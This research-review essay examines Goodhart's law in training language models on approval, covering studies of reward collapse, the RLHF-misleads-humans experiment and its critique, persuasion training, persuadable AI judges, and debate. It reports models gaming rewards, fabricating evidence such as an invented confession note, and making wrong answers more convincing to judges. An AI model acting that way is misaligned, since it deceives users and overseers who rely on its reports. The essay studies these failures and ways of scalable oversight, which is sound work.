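Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." People now call this Goodhart's law and often paraphrase it as saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here the regularity is that coherent answers are more often true, and the pressure is training on approval.

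*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways that selecting for a measure can make it a worse guide to the goal. Two apply most directly to coherence. In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting for the measure also selects for whatever else raises it, as in the worked example. In extremal Goodhart, strong selection picks out unusual cases where the correlation no longer holds.

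Goodhart's law can hold without the goal getting worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls a case benign if the measure stops being informative but the goal still reaches its maximum. In a weak case the goal stays below its maximum, and in a strong case it falls to its minimum. The worked example is closest to the weak case, because accuracy never exceeds 57 percent however large the factor, and at that limit every answer is coherent. Which case applies depends largely on how often the measure makes large errors. If huge overestimates are more common than truly excellent results, the highest scores will mostly be overestimates.

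In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on agreement among its own answers, with no human judges. They had the model answer each math problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. At its peak, the model's accuracy on new problems was about double its accuracy before training. With two of three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the correct answers. With the third, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while agreement jumped, because the model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost any problem.

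*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains the collapse by repeatedly applying the formula from the worked example. If the most common answer is wrong and has a 40 percent share, a factor of 9 raises its share to 86 percent after one full round and 98 percent after two. Real training moves the share in the same direction, but only part of the way each time. He and colleagues tried many settings and found that nearly all of them eventually made the model less accurate. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proves that methods for keeping answers varied can stop the right answer from disappearing, but methods that treat all answers alike can't make it overtake a wrong majority.

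The results are less discouraging for problems outside the training set. He et al. trained a model separately on six problems where the answers it was rewarded for were mostly wrong. The model learned those mistakes more firmly but began to answer two other problems correctly. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unclear when such training works. Shafayat et al. also note that developers can stop training before the collapse if they have a small set of problems with known answers.

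Agreement between answers is also only one kind of coherence. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that learned to give "0" as its final answer to every science problem. In one case its reasoning reached the correct figure of 68.4 grams, but it still answered 0. Asking again would not have exposed the error, because the model would have repeated the 0, but anyone who read the whole answer could have seen the contradiction. Human raters would probably have rejected it, so training on their approval is more likely to produce falsehoods that careful reading doesn't expose either.

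### Which assumptions are empirical

The reweighting formula and the theorems are mathematical, but how raters respond to coherence is an empirical question. Raters are certainly less consistent than the judges in the example. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI replies, then sometimes showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The participants missed 91 percent of the swaps, and some praised the reply they had just rejected.

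Inconsistent ratings weaken selection for coherence. If 80 percent of judges approve each coherent answer, 40 percent approve each incoherent one, and the reward is the share who approve, the factor of 9 shrinks to about 2.4. The likelihood ratio of coherence then falls only to 2.2. But developers could unknowingly restore the original factor by weakening the penalty. Poor ratings can also make a reward model favor other traits, such as length. When Wu randomly swapped half the rating labels, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

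The starting shares and the mix of questions also have to be measured. If only one question in ten were hard, 88 percent of coherent answers would still be true after training, although the likelihood ratio would again be 1.3. People who ask a chatbot the questions that are hardest to look up may face a much worse mix.

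## Experiments on training models to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers before and after it was trained to win approval, to test whether the training made its false answers more convincing. In earlier studies of misleading models, researchers had usually told a model to deceive people or trained it on examples of bad behavior. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training could accidentally make a model mislead people.

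Experiments on training models to win approval distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and how much reward the model receives for it in training. Training can raise the reward without making answers more correct, and the changes that raise it may or may not also make people more likely to judge the answers correct.

### Two tasks and three rewards

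In the first task, the model answered questions about long passages from a dataset called QuALITY. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The team first trained Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier study. They then trained two versions of it with different reward models. One reward model was fitted to people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other to votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

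In the second task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote programs to solve problems from a collection called APPS. The team had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, people mostly judged a program by running two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests supplied with each problem (out of 34 on average). This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

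Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After a practice round, they dropped those who did badly or agreed with everything, which left 35. Each reader had the passage and three minutes per question. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and take about 15 minutes to read, so readers could look things up but couldn't read everything. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run their own tests. The judges in both tasks didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

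| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. With one of the two reading rewards, the readers did worse than chance.

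The false-positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had only one wrong option, so the model chose the same one both times. Readers accepted that answer far more often after training because of the model's new argument.

Error rates rose for 71 and 76 percent of the readers under the two rewards and for 90 percent of the programmers, so a few gullible judges can't explain the change. The judges also worked at least as hard as before, since readers used their full three minutes for both versions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. However, the programming result is based on only ten people and just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .049).

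The team also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their false-positive rates rose much less. On the reading task, their explanations were mostly unconvincing, so readers often answered that they weren't sure. The rise in false positives therefore came from what the other models were rewarded for, not from further training itself.

### From contradictory to consistent arguments

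Wen and colleagues also compared the model's arguments before and after training. Before training, the model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer. In one case it began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, and the reader complained that the argument was "for both points." After training, the model argued for B throughout and convinced the reader. In another case, a reader objected that the untrained model said some robots in a story were programmed to be kind to people but also said they had no protective feelings toward them. A reader called the trained model's argument for the same wrong option "relevant and logical."

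Both versions made up evidence, but the untrained model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. One question was about the effect of moving funds to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The trained model wrongly chose the option that publishers would have more money. It supported this with statistics that the researchers classify as fabricated, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. A reader wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. Even if the $1.7 billion figure were real, it wouldn't have supported the answer, because a gain to the national economy doesn't mean that publishers earn more.

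The researchers describe tendencies and give selected examples, but they didn't count contradictions. If contradictions did become rarer, training removed one of the few warning signs that a non-expert can use. The invented evidence also became more convincing and the fallacies subtler, so it is unclear how much of the 24-point rise in false positives came from greater consistency.

In the Theta experiment, agreement with wrong answers was about 14 points lower when the explanation contradicted itself. If these readers reacted similarly, the rough upper limit on what consistency could explain is a little over half of the rise. Reaching that limit would require every argument to have contradicted itself before training and none to have done so afterward.

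The programs changed in a similar way. Before training, a wrong program usually failed a judge's first test, but afterward it could pass all three to five of the judge's tests. In one case, a judge accepted a program that passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its error was easy to find because the code had a clear structure. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate parts and more complicated logic, so judges had to rely on their tests. Running a program checks it against something outside the answer, but the model learned to pass that check too, because people tend to choose similar simple tests.

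### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on this work but found problems when they ran the published code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they argue that faults in the setup may have produced much of the effect.

On the reading task, the reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the passage, so they could reward correct answers only by how the argument sounded. The model writing the answers was given only part of the passage, because the code cut each one to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged the shortened one insufficient to settle the question in 86 to 88 percent of cases. A model in that position can do little but guess and make the guess sound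 good. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question. Even the starting model released by the original team chose B in 88.5 percent of cases.

On the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model toward dense code that people find hard to read. The critics would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on programs.

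Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper mentions neither the shortened passages nor the reward models' lack of access to them. The second claim is not quite right, because a table in the original paper's appendix leaves the passage out of the inputs it lists for the reward model for arguments. But the table also leaves the passage out of the answering model's inputs, even though the code gave that model a shortened version, so a reader could easily take both omissions for shorthand.

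The original team replied that they had withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They stand by their claim that the misleading behavior was unintended, but grant that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

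The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model it trained. Many raters do judge answers without reading the sources, but a developer who wanted correct answers about a passage would normally let the model read it.

### One corrected run

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three settings, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both the reward model and the answering model the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed around 50 percent. When the model could find the right answer and the reward model could recognize it, training on approval mostly taught the model to answer correctly.

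They then reintroduced both faults but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the passage. But the effect they were looking for, rising reward with falling accuracy, didn't return. The new model or the new instructions must have been enough to prevent it. This contradicts their summary, which attributes the effect entirely to the two faults, but supports their view that the original result is fragile.

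They also use a strict definition of the effect. It excludes a model whose arguments become more convincing while its accuracy stays at chance, even though the original experiment reported something close to this. They did not have people judge the corrected model's answers, so nobody knows whether its remaining mistakes were more or less convincing than before.

The original human results still stand, because the critics don't dispute that readers accepted more wrong answers after training. But the experiment supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. If a model usually can't know the answer and learns from a judge that can't check it, the model's wrong answers can become much more convincing to people. This resembles the hard questions in the earlier worked example, where judges approved whatever was coherent. The same could happen when a chatbot answers an obscure question from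 memory and is rated by someone who won't look it up. The experiment can't show how often commercial training creates these conditions, and the 24-point increases shouldn't be treated as typical.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. They call this "clearly true" in theory and say that it has happened in products on the market. In those cases, however, the companies had trained on feedback from users reacting to replies in their own conversations, while ordinary approval training uses paid annotators. The critics think this difference matters. Their statement is also about misleading people in general, which includes flattery as well as coherent falsehoods.

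### Training a model to persuade

A reward can also pay for persuasion directly. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, a London court, between 1674 and 1913. In each game, a model with 4 billion or 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor and received a list of the evidence. A larger model played a juror. The prosecutor made three speeches, and after each one the juror replied and gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. The reward was

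reward = final probability − starting probability + 0.1 × format score

The format score only rewarded the model for laying out its speeches correctly. The rest of the reward depended on how far the juror moved toward a conviction.

Before training, the two models raised the stubborn juror's probability by 0.49 and 0.37 on average. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 0.86, to about 0.96. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Fabrication also increased in two games the models had not trained on, one about selling a house and one about nutrition.

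In one trial, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor model began mostly with real evidence, including that a constable had found the clothes under a bed in a room that Gutteridge unlocked. The juror's probability of guilt rose to 0.45, and the juror explained that there was still no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In its next speech, the model invented a note in Gutteridge's handwriting ("I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell.") and a surveillance video from a pub.

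The note fits the rest of the case very well because it names the place where the constable found the clothes and supplies the confession that the juror had just asked for. The video also fits the prosecutor's story, but anyone who knows when the trial took place could reject it, since no pub had surveillance video by 1913. Comparing the speeches would not expose either one. To recognize the note as false, the juror would have needed the list of evidence.

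The juror didn't have that list. It was also told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out, but that any evidence presented was true. A juror who believes this has good reason to accept the note. Readers of chatbot answers don't usually get such a guarantee, though some may trust the chatbot as if they had.

This reward differs from ordinary approval training in ways that make fabrication more likely. Wei and colleagues assigned the prosecutor its conclusion in advance, so it could never earn a reward by changing its mind. A chatbot can choose its answer, and if its raters know the subject, it can score well by being right. The prosecutor's reward also grew with how far it moved the juror, whereas a rater usually compares two answers without any stake in the outcome. The stubborn juror, who started at 0.1, could move further than the neutral juror, who started at 0.5, and led to more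 fabrication. By the end of training, the smaller model fabricated something in nearly all games against the stubborn juror, compared with 73 percent against the neutral one.

The researchers also looked at which of 42 persuasive strategies were associated with larger changes in the juror's probability. False information had one of the strongest associations, as did distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes. The reward was the same whichever strategy worked, so nothing in the training favored honest ones. The study shows that this kind of reward can produce invented support, but not that the support became more coherent, because the researchers didn't measure how coherent the speeches were.

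Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. The researchers took fabricated claims from three stages of training and asked the models whether each one was true of the case. Models further along in training accepted more of the same false claims as true, even though they could see the evidence. Extra training made the models almost perfect at recognizing fabrications but hardly reduced their use of forbidden strategies. But when the researchers listed those strategies in the prosecutor's instructions and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one that an AI auditor found, the models used them less than half as often. They also became much less persuasive than models trained without the penalty. The auditor detected fabrication using the list of evidence, which the juror never saw.

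The juror was a language model and the prosecutors were small language models, so real people might have reacted differently. Many people would have been suspicious of the video. But how AI judges react also matters, because developers increasingly use them in place of human raters.

### How explanations change AI judges' verdicts

If an AI judge supplies the reward, whatever sways the judge affects what the trained model learns. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that can process both images and text. The main test had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause mistakes, each with a proposed answer. The models saw the image and judged whether the answer was correct, which it was in 84 cases and not in the other 96. For each question, the researchers kept the image and proposed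 answer the same and changed only the accompanying text.

| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written together with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic text that would suit any answer | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning for a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

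Judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with any supporting explanation. Plain explanations worked as well as arguments that used techniques such as flattery, threats or appeals to authority. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" with no explanation attached, it still accepted the same answer more than a third of the time after an explanation was added.

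The last two rows suggest that the judges were responding to the fit between the explanation and the answer, not just to the extra text. Generic text made them slightly more likely to reject an answer, while reasoning for a different question made them much more likely to reject it. In a small check with four human raters, matching reasoning scored 4.8 out of 5 for readability and 4.7 for coherence with the answer. Mismatched reasoning scored 4.1 for readability but only 1.9 for coherence. This experiment is better evidence about coherence than the earlier ones because readability changed much less than coherence did. It also shows a drawback of judging by coherence, since the judges rejected more than half of the right answers when the explanation didn't match.

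### Separating the bar from the ability

A judge who rejects fewer wrong answers may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes these two possibilities. It represents a judge's impression of each answer as a number, which is higher on average for right answers, though the ranges for right and wrong answers overlap. The judge accepts every answer whose number is above a threshold.

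The theory measures the judge's ability by the distance between the two averages, called d′ ("d prime"), and the height of the bar by the criterion, c:

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A share of 50 percent becomes 0, and 16 percent becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A c of 0 means the judge's threshold for accepting an answer is midway between the averages for right and wrong answers, and a lower c means the judge accepts more answers.

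Without explanations, the average rejection rates of 42.4 and 23.3 percent convert to z-scores of −0.19 and −0.73, so d′ is 0.54 and c is −0.46. With plain explanations, d′ is 0.61 and c is −0.84. The judges became much more willing to accept answers, while their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones hardly changed. Cai and colleagues also calculated both measures for each judge separately and got a similar result. On average, c fell by 0.39 and d′ rose by 0.04, though the margin of error for d′ includes both a modest rise and a modest fall.

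A judge's approval is still less informative when the judge accepts answers more readily. Without an explanation, judges accepted an average of 76.7 percent of right answers and 57.6 percent of wrong ones, so an acceptance had a likelihood ratio of 1.33. With a plain explanation, the rates were 87.4 and 70.3 percent, and the ratio fell to 1.24. Rejections became more informative, because a judge who seldom rejects anything tends to do so only when an answer looks clearly wrong. The change barely shows in overall accuracy, which fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3 percent, because the judges also accepted more of the right answers. People in the Theta experiment reacted to explanations in much the same way.

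When they saw an explanation, the eight models with openly available parameters rejected wrong answers less often, by about 20 points on average, while two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected them more often. The researchers set the commercial models to reason as little as possible, so judges that think for longer might do better. Knowing the answer didn't fully protect the judges. On a set of easy questions, they got 93 percent right on their own, yet persuasive explanations still reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84 to 77 percent.

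Cai and colleagues didn't train any models on these verdicts, and the effect on training would depend on how developers turn verdicts into rewards. If a model is rewarded whenever the judge accepts its answer, it can earn more reward by adding a supporting explanation without changing the answer. On the average figures, that would raise the acceptance of its wrong answers from 58 to 70 percent. If the judge compares two answers that both have explanations, being more willing to accept explained answers makes little difference because it helps both. The judge would then favor the answer whose explanation seems to support it better, which may not be the true one.

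Judges shown a persuasive explanation rejected wrong answers a quarter more often, on average, when they were also told to be conservative about accepting answers. Telling them to work out their own answer first raised the rejection rate by 13 percent. But the instruction to be conservative improved one model by 23 percentage points and made another slightly worse, so developers would have to test it on the judge they plan to use.

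## Evidence a non-expert can add from outside the answer

A judge who can't tell whether an explanation is true can still look for evidence about its source. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice with no opinions worth relying on can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their past record.

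### What a novice can learn about an expert

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice can't judge. But if one expert in a dispute rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't assess any of the points. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. Chatbots reply quickly and smoothly on every subject, so their manner is little help in judging which subjects they are reliable on, and a chatbot answering alone has no opponent to rebut.

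Agreement from other experts is evidence only if they judge at least partly for themselves. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds nothing to his opinion. The same is true if they follow him only 80 or 40 percent of the time, as long as they are no more likely to follow him when he is right than when he is wrong. A second expert must be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right. Huemer later used this condition in his attempt to rescue coherentism. The second expert can meet it by running a separate experiment, or by studying the first one's reasons and being ready to reject them.

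A few people who judge a claim independently can outweigh a large group who repeat one source. Suppose each independent opinion for a claim multiplies its odds by 3, and each one against it divides them by 3. Three independent experts in favor multiply the odds by 27, while twenty opponents who all repeat one leader divide them by 3. Likewise, twenty web pages that copied a chatbot's claim count as one source, and a second model's agreement adds evidence only to the extent that it avoids the first model's mistakes.

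Degrees and licenses are appraisals by other experts, so they raise the same question of independence. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is its score on an exam with official answers. A score of 90 percent on a medical exam is evidence from outside the answer, but it doesn't show which of the chatbot's answers are wrong.

A novice can often discover more easily whether a source has an interest in the answer. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot's developer has an interest in answers that users like. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is hard for outsiders to see. Companies that train competing chatbots on people's ratings may all introduce the same bias.

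Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the novice's best evidence. A novice who can't judge an expert's new answers may still be able to check the old ones, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and obvious later. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the street there will know on the day. Similarly, a driver who couldn't have diagnosed a fault can tell that the car now starts.

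Even a short record of right and wrong answers can be strong evidence of an adviser's reliability. Suppose an adviser on two-option questions is equally likely to be right 90 percent of the time or to be guessing. Four right answers in a row multiply the odds that the adviser is not guessing by (0.9/0.5)⁴, or about 10.5, which raises the probability from 50 to 91 percent. Four wrong answers lower it to less than 1 percent. This calculation requires knowing which answers were right, and people who ask a chatbot about batteries or history often never find out.

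### Advisers with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people learn from an AI adviser's record, with and without feedback. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, every adviser argued against the participant's answer.

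The first experiment had 123 students, who got feedback after every conversation in the form of the right answer. The fifth question was one they were unsure about. The second experiment repeated this with 128 students and no feedback. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback. Its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent confidence on average), so the adviser always argued for a false answer at the end, however good its record. The fourth experiment recruited adults online, gave everyone feedback, and compared AI advisers with other participants playing the same role. People also felt confident about its fifth question, but only half of them were right. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

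| Experiment | Feedback | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participants unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participants unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participants confident and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: participants confident and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

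With feedback, people relied much less on an AI adviser that had been wrong. Without feedback, an adviser that had argued for four false answers was about as persuasive as one that had argued for four true ones, and the gap between 48 and 38 percent could easily be chance. Even with feedback, participants in the first experiment who were unsure of their own answer still followed the unhelpful adviser 61 percent of the time.

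The 67 percent figure also shows that a good record can mislead people. These participants had the right answer, and an adviser with a perfect record talked them out of it. Among participants who got no feedback, the same adviser succeeded only 38 percent of the time. It is usually sensible to trust a source that has been right four times out of four, but that trust persists when the source is wrong.

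In the third experiment, some advisers gave only a one-line hint stating the answer. Hints persuaded 17 percent of people and conversations persuaded 42 percent, but a good track record made both more persuasive to a similar degree. Participants therefore seem to have mainly learned how often the source was right, rather than built a relationship with it.

Participants also trusted the AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the AI adviser in their first conversation, before it had a track record, adopted its answer 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for human advisers. People mostly learned from feedback when to withdraw trust. Without feedback, they noticed some mistakes but didn't act on them. In the second experiment, they estimated that the helpful adviser had been wrong less often than the unhelpful one, but followed both equally.

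Feedback also didn't reveal the adviser's motives. Participants in the first experiment thought the unhelpful adviser was about as likely to have made honest errors as to have been told to mislead them.

The participants earned nothing for being right and had all five conversations in one session, so people might be more careful with a real decision. The AI advisers were also told which answer to give, whereas a chatbot normally generates its own. But the experiments show that several conversations with an AI don't give the user a track record if the user never learns how its answers turned out.

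### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

Being persuaded by an AI adviser is weak evidence that its answer is true, because true answers are not much easier to defend than false ones. Jones and colleagues combined the conversations in which the truth of the adviser's answer was unrelated to its record. In these conversations, advisers persuaded people who disagreed with them 81 percent of the time when arguing for a true answer and 71 percent of the time when arguing for a false one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.14.

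The advantage of truth grew with people's existing confidence in their own answers, from about 1 percentage point at 50 percent confidence to 17 points at 90 percent, mainly because people who were confident and right were harder to persuade. This is little help to a typical chatbot user, who asks because they don't know the answer. Confidence was also a poor guide by itself on these questions, since 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

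True answers had an advantage only in conversation. In the first four rounds of the third experiment, among people without feedback, AI advisers succeeded 81 percent of the time with true answers and 48 percent with false ones. One-line hints succeeded 25 percent of the time with true answers and 32 percent with false ones. Something in the discussion, perhaps a contradiction or an implausible step, helped people resist false claims.

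Some false positions were very hard to defend coherently. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half the size it reached on day 10. The answer is day 9. An adviser that argues for day 5 has to explain how something that doubles daily took five days to double once, and anyone can see the problem without knowing about baking. AI advisers assigned to argue for day 5 conceded 54 percent of the time, and this question produced almost half of all the advisers' concessions. On 11 of the 30 questions, the advisers never conceded.

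Across all the experiments, AI advisers conceded in 8 percent of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer, and in only 1 of the 1,467 in which they argued for a true one. A concession is therefore very strong evidence of error, since it was more than a hundred times as likely when the answer was false. But holding firm is almost no evidence of truth, because advisers also held firm in 92 percent of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.09. Newer models may concede even less often. GPT-4.5 was the adviser in the first three experiments, and GPT-5, the adviser in the fourth, never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had by then dropped the questions with the most concessions, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6 percent of the conversations in which it argued for a false answer.

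### Debate before a non-expert

The baker's question is unusual because it contains the fact that refutes the false answer. Usually someone has to supply that fact. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and others proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Each debater wins by exposing the other's errors, so it has a reason to mention facts that a coherent answer left out. A debater arguing against the Hamburg answer could point out that no record of the test exists.

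The best-known early evidence comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Human judges answered questions about stories they couldn't see, taken from QuALITY, the reading dataset in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo that could read the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and software marked their quotations as verified if the words appeared in the story. Judges were right 60 percent of the time with no help, 78 percent after questioning a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly assigned answer, and 88 percent after a debate.

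The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. With AI judges, this made verdicts less accurate when the judge had a lone adviser, as one would expect from selecting for approval. It made verdicts more accurate when the judge had two debaters, because it helped the side with the true answer more than its opponent.

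Khan and colleagues point out that this depended on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater with the false answer could have made up another version of the story, and the judge couldn't have told which was real. The judge would then have been like the phone owner choosing between a laboratory in Hamburg and one in Lyon.

Later human studies found smaller benefits. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, half of them with mainstream views on the disease and half skeptical. The AI advisers could cite reference documents. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose judges so that about half started with a false belief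 about the topic. They also required each debater to follow a coherent line of reasoning, so coherence alone gave the judges little help.

| Study | With a single adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 78% (60% without help) | 88% (60% without help) |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate beat a single adviser by 15 points among people with mainstream views, but by under 5 points among skeptics, a difference that could have been chance. A lone adviser did the most harm when it argued for a false answer to someone who had started out right. Only 49 percent of those judgments were still right at the end. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in an earlier human study, many judges with a lone adviser went wrong because the adviser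 obscured the relevant evidence.

Judges in Carro and colleagues' study gained 16 points, but almost 9 of those could have come from random guessing after the debate, because the judges started below 50 percent. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting judges discuss the debate added nothing, which fits Goldman's view that independent opinions are worth more than those people adopt from each other.

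In these three studies, the lone adviser argued for the false answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would have been right half the time. Real chatbots are usually right more often, which makes debate harder to justify. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used a more realistic comparison. They told 192 non-experts that an AI model was right most of the time but not always, and each answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants read its arguments for both answers before chatting with it, and the other half only chatted with it.

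People who read both arguments were right 73 percent of the time and the others 69 percent, a difference that could be chance. Neither group beat the 75 percent they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. The opposing arguments helped on questions the model got wrong, but these were only a quarter of the total. In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer although the model had originally got it wrong. In 40 of these, they had got contradictory information from the model, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both.

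Looking things up didn't reliably help either. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues let participants research a model's answers online, and the participants became more confident in its answers, even wrong ones. The links in the Theta experiment helped more, but its researchers had checked them in advance.

A single critique may help a judge about as much as a full debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had AI judges decide whether a stronger model had solved programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models, and lowered the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge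 at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. Non-experts would often have trouble checking such objections.

### What each kind of evidence costs, and whether training could defeat it

| Evidence | What it adds to coherence | Cost to the judge | Could approval training produce it without accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to objections | How the adviser copes with challenges | A few minutes, but someone must know what to ask | Yes, if judges reward confident replies |
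| Agreement of other sources | A chance to catch errors the others don't share | Little, though independence is hard to establish | Yes, if the same ratings shape all the models |
| Exam scores | A comparison with experts' answers | Little, if someone publishes them | Not easily, if the questions are new |
| Interests | A reason to expect errors in one direction | Little | Not applicable, since this is a fact about the developer |
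| Track record | A comparison with what actually happened | Waiting for outcomes and recording them | Only on questions that nobody checks |
| Debate | Facts that the other side left out | Reading both cases, about 11 minutes per claim in Rahman and colleagues' study | Partly, if debaters learn the judge's weaknesses |

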